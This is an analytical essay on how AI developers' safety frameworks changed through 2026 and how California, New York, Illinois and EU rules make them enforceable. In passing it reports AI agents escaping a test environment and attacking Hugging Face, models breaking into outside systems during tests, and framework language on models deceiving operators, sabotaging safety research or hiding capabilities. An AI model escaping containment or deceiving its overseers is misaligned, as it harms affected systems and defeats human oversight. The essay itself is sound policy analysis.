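The first version sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models that existed then, and ASL-3 covered the next, more dangerous kind. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind, and to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" so that it would always have the next rules before it needed them.

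| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised a pause if safeguards fell behind, and each new level's rules in advance |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widened the escape clause, made the tests less prescriptive and lengthened the interval between them |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
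| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the pause, added Risk Reports and a roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Reworded the research threshold, stated that the company could still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the company's trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised a weapons threshold and the rules for updates between reports |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the research threshold again, let reports describe the situation up to 30 days before publication |

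Anthropic issued four versions of its safety policy in the first 29 months and five in the next four and a half months. It then stopped for a while, and version 3.4 is still the newest listed on the policy page, which Anthropic updated on 2 December 2026.

Early versions of Anthropic's framework had an escape clause in a footnote, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened. At first, Anthropic could loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. From version 2.0, it could do so if another developer had reached one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without "equivalent" safeguards, a condition that ordinary competition between developers could meet. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

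Anthropic made two other changes just before the old wording would have constrained it. On 31 March 2025, version 2.1 dropped the promise to define the next safety level in advance. On 14 May, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, without having set out ASL-4 in the detail it had once promised.

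Anthropic gave a reason for each change in its changelog. It argued that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels, so it would review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk that ASL-3 was meant to address. Both reasons are plausible, but a company that can amend its own promise will examine the wording most closely when the promise is about to bind it, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or making an excuse.

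The promise had effects while it lasted. In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic says the ASL-3 requirement led it to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and that the burden was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that sentence and much else.

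| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards fall short | Promised only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | A company commitment for later models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated research | Two thresholds, the lower one requiring a written case that risks were acceptable | One threshold, close to the old higher one |
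| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Reports on overall risk | None at set intervals | Every three to six months, including some unreleased models |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A public roadmap of goals, not binding |
| Staff channel for reporting violations, yearly outside check on procedures | Yes | Kept |

As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It cancelled future obligations, which were the expensive ones.

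The change to the research threshold deserves more suspicion than it got. The lower of the two old thresholds applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic removed the threshold fourteen days later. However, without waiting for a model to reach the threshold, the company had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage by each new model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement, and this partly overlapped with the written case the threshold would have required. After the change, the disclosure remained, but Anthropic no longer had a duty to show that risks were acceptable.

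### The argument about competitors

Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that the danger from AI depends on every developer, not just one. If a careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The careful company also loses its place at the frontier, where it could study the most capable models and influence other developers. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe. In an interview that Semafor quoted, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

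The company had further reasons. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial produced ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. The research organization RAND had also judged that no one could yet achieve the highest level of security for model weights.

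Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected a rival to make the promise too hard to keep, though it concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Under the old escape clause, it could have waited until that happened. Williams and Freund consider that option and reject it, because a company that has to invoke such a clause has a strong incentive to argue that its contribution to the danger is small.

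They also describe a less visible change in which safeguards apply by default. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if a competitor was careless. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and must strengthen them in particular cases. It will delay development if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, or "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. As Anthropic admits, companies rarely have such evidence about one another. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be, the new policy leaves out the strong safeguards that the old one would have kept.

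The argument also relies on the claim that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls this a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices because recruits and customers ask about them. He concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still influence its rivals this way to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026) uses both concessions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that if the practices at the "top" are still inadequate, pulling other companies towards them does not justify speeding everyone up.

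Williams and Freund started with a negative verdict and ended up with a mixed one. They worry that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also fear that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding any disclosure. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They would have liked more commitments that don't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals.

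That seems a fair judgment about transparency, but there is more reason to worry about conduct. A company can conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is high and still explain why it is going ahead, and readers can then only object.

### Whether the new reports appeared

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0, in February 2026. The second came out on 14 August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Counting from 24 February, that was ten days before the six-month limit. The next is due by the middle of February 2027.

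The second report was on time partly because the rules had just become easier. Version 3.4 introduced the 30-day margin five weeks before publication, and the report, with a cut-off of 15 July, seems to have used all of it. The margin is sensible for a 186-page document, and the company explained it openly. However, a report could now omit an internal model introduced in the few weeks before publication. A separate rule requires an update within 30 days if the company decides that such a model is much riskier than its predecessors.

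The report was unflattering to Anthropic, which raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that its filters against bioweapons questions had been off for eleven months during conversations with contractors, a total of 133 million exchanges, and it downgraded its February verdict as a result, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report*. No outsider could have found this, so the disclosure is good evidence that the report was more than publicity. It is equally good evidence that the February report had been wrong without anyone outside knowing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the changes to the policy since the previous report, so readers don't have to compare versions themselves.

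In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the outside testing group METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from that review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

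The choice of which risks to cover matters too. The August report does not include cyberattacks among the main dangers it analyses, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds odd. That summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Williams and Freund had already noticed that version 3.0 removed the policy's references to cyber operations.

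Anthropic has a short but decent record of meeting its roadmap goals. It announced in April 2026 that it had met two. It met another, an automated system for finding ways around its bioweapons filters, on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves each finished goal in its original wording, with its target date and how confident the company had been of reaching it. That makes it difficult to lower a goal quietly and then declare success. But Anthropic chose the goals, so readers can't tell from the page whether they were demanding.

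### Admitting that a threshold has been met

Anthropic had argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a threshold had been crossed. If so, the company should have become more willing to declare a crossing once doing so no longer risked triggering costly safeguards or a pause. It declared one nine months after the rewrite.

On 10 November 2026, shortly before going public, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In a system card dated the day before, the company had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the same threshold. Both statements can be true, because the system card covered a single model and the filing covered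 the direction of the company's research.

The prediction came true, but the rewrite may not be the reason. A company that misleads investors in a share prospectus can be sued, which is a strong motive for candour independent of the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR had also just made it awkward for Anthropic to stay silent. On 5 November, after examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Ortutay (2026) reported the estimate in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A doubled pace with AI as a likely cause very nearly matches the definition of the threshold.

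Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, a model at the equivalent threshold would have needed security strong enough to resist theft by hostile states. Version 3.4 requires the company to pursue a list of safety projects and report on them.

The declaration may also trigger a disclosure duty. Anthropic must get a full outside review of any Risk Report that leaves out information important to judging the risk and covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the research threshold. The declaration rested on models Anthropic had yet to build, so the company could argue that none of its existing models qualifies. The February 2027 report will show whether it takes that position.

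### A training run that started late

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He also wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Ortutay reports that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

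Nothing in version 3.4 appears to have required the delay. Anthropic would have been obliged to wait if there were "clear evidence" of a lead, but that is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of leading US developers as rarely more than a few months apart. The company used the freedom it had spelled out in version 3.1 to pause whenever it thinks fit. It announced no pause in training during the 29 months in which it promised to pause if necessary, then announced one nine months after dropping the promise.

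For now, the evidence for the delay is Amodei's word, because outsiders can't observe a training run that hasn't begun. News reports also differ over what had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a halt to the general release of new advanced models, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists paused launches among the company's voluntary practices. The public can at least check whether a launch has been paused.

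The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher that day despite its caution. One day's trading proves little, but the rise is some evidence against the idea that slowing down always hurts a developer in a competitive market.

The essay repeats version 3.0's division between what the industry should do and what Anthropic will do. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, that developers must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up.

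In an earlier case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the July 2025 release of a model whose weights anyone could download, saying the company needed more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. To test the model against its safety framework, OpenAI tried to train a version to be as dangerous as possible. It concluded that even this version fell short of the framework's "High" threshold, and released the original model in August. The public knew about the delay because OpenAI had already announced the model.

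### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In its December 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to release only models whose risk it rated medium or lower after adding safeguards, and to continue developing only those it rated high or lower. In April 2025 it reduced its four ratings to two. Models with "High" capability need sufficient safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capability also need them during development.

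The 2025 version also has an escape clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This clause is better than Anthropic's old footnote, mainly because the public acknowledgment would let people challenge a weakening that might otherwise go unnoticed.

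OpenAI was less careful about announcing changes to the framework itself. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that its list of changes left one out. OpenAI no longer required tests of fine-tuned versions of a model, meaning versions with further training for a particular purpose, unless it planned to release the weights.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses softer language. The original version set a target of new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. The February 2025 version promised only to test "regularly", without setting an interval. It also presented its security measures partly as advice to the industry, because they protect society only if other developers adopt them too. Anthropic divided its policy in the same way a year later. If a model poses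 a serious risk that Google has not dealt with, the company aims to inform the relevant government authorities, but it makes no matching promise to tell the public. A September 2025 revision strengthened the commitments on Google's own conduct by extending safety reviews to some large internal uses of its models.

Meta's February 2025 framework was in one respect the strictest, because it committed the company to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" level. But Meta counted a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with existing tools. If a rival released a model that could help plan an attack, Meta's own model with the same ability would no longer be unique, and Meta could keep developing it without announcing that it was relying on this exception.

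### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

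Anthropic still came first, with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A company can drop its best-known promise and rank first because the grades depend on many things besides keeping promises and its competitors did poorly.

The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, and its panel included researchers who share its concerns, among them Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. This is a good reason to treat the letter grades as opinions, but it matters less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions. Anthropic agrees that its promise is gone and disputes only whether losing it was bad.

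The grades also depend on what companies choose to reveal. They are based mostly on published policies, research and press reports, plus a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes developers who release their weights, since their customers decide which safety controls to add. The objection is reasonable for safeguards, but a company that releases its weights can still publish a framework or answer a survey.

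### The people who write the reports

Like the Pentagon's casualty counts, a safety framework depends on staff, in this case to run tests and write up the results. OpenAI has struggled to keep anyone in charge of that work. Aleksander Madry, its first head of preparedness, moved to another job in July 2024, seven months after the framework appeared. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025, and in December 2025 the company was advertising for a new head. A committee continued to review models, so the reports did not stop, but the people who made the original promises were no longer there to object when a later report contained less.

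Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety concerns in September 2026 and spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco offices on the day its shares began trading. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months.

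Departures like these weaken a company's reporting, but the people who leave sometimes inform the public better than the reports do. They can do so only if they are free to speak. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI once used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. It gave up that practice in May 2024 after journalists exposed it.

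According to Nolan, by late November 2026 Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, some of them senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety work. Amodei described the earlier moves as indefinite. The company's policy requires the officer in charge to ensure that the work has sufficient resources but sets no minimum, so Anthropic could move the same people back without amending the policy.

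## Turning a published promise into a legal duty

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. No law had required that promise, but for nearly eight weeks a California statute, SB 53, had required the company to publish a safety framework and follow it. Williams and Freund note that this kind of law was built on the developers' voluntary frameworks. In its findings, the legislature credited the major developers with making such frameworks an industry practice, but said their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public.

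### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), the law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

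A large developer must post a framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer writes these rules itself, but breaking them has been illegal since the start of 2026, when before it was only a broken promise.

The law also bars a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text with a justification.

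| What the developer must provide | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Review at least once a year | The public |
| Changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days of a material change | The public |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | On or before release | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
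| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |

The deadline for model reports settles much of what critics and companies argued about under the White House commitments. A system card counts as the report, so a card published three weeks after the model now misses a legal deadline. A company also cannot exempt a model just by saying it is not at the frontier, because the test is how much computing power went into it, including any earlier model it was built from. One remaining gap is that giving outsiders a model mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as release, and a company might stretch that exception to cover an "experimental" version.

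In its report, a large developer must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum level of detail, so the report can be thin. If the company removes information to protect trade secrets or security, it must describe what kind of information is missing and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Only the state's attorney general can sue. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. For the smallest company in the "large" category, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Late amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The amendments also added the good-faith exception and removed whistleblower protection for contractors.

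That last change matters because outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its framework. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Verification is the less developed part, since California gets summaries, incident reports and tips from protected employees, but the statute doesn't provide for an inspector or auditor.

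### The hack that fell outside the law

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California's SB 53 did not cover the attack, though someone might expect a law on AI safety incidents to do so (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

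SB 53 leaves out the hack because of how it defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts too, but the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify without injuring anyone, but only if it does so outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour and the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The late amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks leaving out the hack was a mistake.

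California pursued OpenAI anyway, under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in mid-November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its cover, but not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

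No court has tested these allegations. But the suit shows that a state can sometimes act on a voluntary statement without a transparency statute. If a company tells the public that it tests its models safely, a general law against misleading people may be enough. The suit also gives companies a reason to say less about their testing, since a company that gives no assurances is harder to accuse of misleading anyone.

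### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Both largely copy California's law.

Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, write that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write detailed rules. The office can close a loophole without waiting for the legislature, but under a less interested governor it could loosen its rules the same way. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that large developers will pay charges that fund the oversight, so the office should be harder to defund than one that depends on a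 yearly budget. To reach agreement, New York dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and lowered the fines.

Illinois restored the audit requirement. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a guide by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that the process works.

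| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

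A successor who wanted to stop publishing would need all three states to change their laws, or Congress to override them. A framework published in New York can also be read in California, so for most purposes the strictest law sets the standard everywhere.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but it was activating the associated safeguards.

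According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special protection against misalignment in models with high cybersecurity risk, so that they do not deceive their operators, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. The Midas Project, the group that had spotted Anthropic's deleted commitments, alleged that the "High" rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI had released the model without the required protection. If so, OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework.

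OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for a long time, and that it did not consider that condition met. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card.

OpenAI's defence is awkward because the clarification appeared on the day of release, in the system card for the model whose safeguards are in question, so it looks a lot like a change to the rule. Yet SB 53 may allow a change made this way. If the text always meant what OpenAI says, the company complied. If the system card did change the framework, OpenAI had 30 days after the change to publish the new version and a justification. The Midas Project's best reply would be that the old text was still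 in force when OpenAI decided to release the model. The good-faith exception would not settle the matter, since it protects statements and not a failure to follow the framework.

The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating. No official ruling or fine over the release is known, and the November lawsuit concerns the attack on Hugging Face. Ten months is not long for a state investigation, so the office's silence doesn't mean it sided with OpenAI. But developers still have no guidance on how strictly California will interpret an ambiguous framework, and the easiest conclusion for them to draw is that ambiguous wording helps them.

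Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project complained that SB 53 sets a very low bar, since a company can choose its own plan and change it when it needs to. His complaint seems fair. But without the law, this would have been another argument about a broken promise, and OpenAI would have had less reason to explain which words it was relying on.

### Promising less once promises count

A law that enforces whatever a company promises gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose a framework commits a developer to test each model every three months, and the developer expects to miss one test in twenty. Even if the attorney general catches every failure and always gets the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is at most $50,000 per test, which is trivial for a developer with $500 million in revenue. A public finding that it broke its own safety rules would cost far more, and so would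 the lawsuit. The developer's lawyers can avoid all of these costs by changing "every three months" to "regularly".

Anthropic dealt with this by keeping two documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy", describing what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds legal requirements.

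There is a decent case for the split. With a single document, failing to meet any ambitious commitment could break the law, so fewer such commitments would get through legal review. Anthropic can keep experimenting in the voluntary policy, and legislatures can copy what works, which is more or less how SB 53 came about.

The state has the least power to enforce the most demanding promises. Anthropic's pause promise was part of its voluntary policy, so SB 53's rule on justifying changes did not obviously apply when the company dropped the promise, though it published its reasons anyway. California could argue that the policy also fits the law's broad definition of a framework, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, but nobody has tested that argument in court. The ban on misleading statements is easier to apply because it covers anything a developer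 says about catastrophic risk from its models. A false claim in one of Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports could therefore break the law, even if abandoning the reports would not.

The compliance document covers cyber offence and radiological and nuclear threats, all of which Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy in February 2026. An official list of risks would protect such coverage better than leaving the choice to a company. SB 53 partly provides one by including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk.

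Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, saying that it would formalize practices many frontier developers already followed. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, the company also argued that a requirement on everyone would stop rivals from rolling back their safety commitments to gain an edge. This is the strongest argument for the law, because a common legal minimum would prevent the pattern seen when one clothing firm takes down its factory list and the others follow. But SB 53 lets each developer set much of its own minimum, so rivals can still compete by writing weaker frameworks.

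On 18 November 2026, California Governor Newsom published recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for AI developers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown among the proposals. These need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide how hard to push for them.

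### A voluntary code attached to a law

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice gives them an agreed way to show that they comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security.

By September 2026, the European Commission had listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and TechInformed reports that it criticized the rest of the code for "overreach". No Chinese company was on the first list.

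Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act, Euronews (2025) reported. The complaint that the code exceeds the act is serious because, if regulators treat a voluntary code as the normal way to obey a law, its extra demands become hard to refuse. The US government went further and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

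Meta's refusal to sign the AI code did not free it from the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a developer outside the code must show compliance in other ways. A signatory that left would presumably also keep its legal duties, but it would lose the easier way of showing that it meets them, along with the lighter scrutiny and smaller fines that Bertuzzi says signatories can expect. That makes leaving the AI code much less attractive than leaving the EU's disinformation code, which freed Twitter in 2023 from the reports it had promised there.

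Some names have nevertheless disappeared from the list of signatories. TechInformed counted more than 25 signatories in August 2025. Accexible was on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but was missing from the September version, without explanation. Small firms may have closed, merged or stopped developing models.

The code is also less useful to the public than SB 53. Under the safety chapter, developers send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, but they must publish summaries only where publication helps assess or reduce the risk. A successor who wanted less public scrutiny could remain a signatory, keep the regulator informed and publish very little.

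### Washington's attempts to override the states

State laws keep a disclosure mandatory when a company changes its chief executive, but Congress can override them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception means a future administration might be able to remove some disclosures by agreement with one company.

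President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, and this one did not stop New York from enacting its law or Illinois from enacting one seven months later.

Two proposals in Congress would go further. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers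 of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also override state laws, while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models.

Congress had enacted neither by early December 2026, so the state laws stand. If a version of the House draft passes, SB 53 would remain law, but nobody could enforce the parts the draft covers, and what companies published would depend on the new federal duty. A developer could then drop its published framework by pointing to a narrower federal disclosure requirement, as Trump did when he dropped the count of drone strike deaths.

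California and Illinois have written into law a safer way for federal rules to replace their own. California's emergency office can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's only if it is at least substantially equivalent, and the office must withdraw that acceptance if the federal rule later weakens. Illinois applies a similar test to incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A federal law could override both states' rules without meeting these tests.

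### The federal government's lists of its own AI

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, and these lists have passed through two changes of president. Trump created them through Executive Order 13960 in December 2020, in the last weeks of his first term, and only that order required them when Biden took office. Congress then wrote them into the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence act for 2023, so a statute required them by the time Trump began his second term.

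Biden kept the order, and his officials expanded the inventories. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 2024 guidance standardized the definitions and asked agencies about possible adverse effects. Compliance had been poor. After reviewing 23 civilian agencies, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, told 15 of them to add required information to their inventories. GAO's later *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) shows that reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

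After Trump returned to office, the White House budget office (OMB) replaced Biden's guidance but kept the inventories of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites the statute, the 2020 order and an OMB memo as separate grounds for them. OMB published the combined list for 2025 on 14 April 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The list has 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 uses the year before. About half of the 2025 uses were in operation or on trial.

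A longer list can mean more AI or better reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the increase was "probably both and also NASA." NASA's list went from about 18 uses to 425 in a year, but the total for the other agencies still rose 83%. FedScoop also found that agencies differed widely in how much they disclosed about "high-impact" uses, which have to meet minimum standards for managing risk and are the ones the public would most want to read about.

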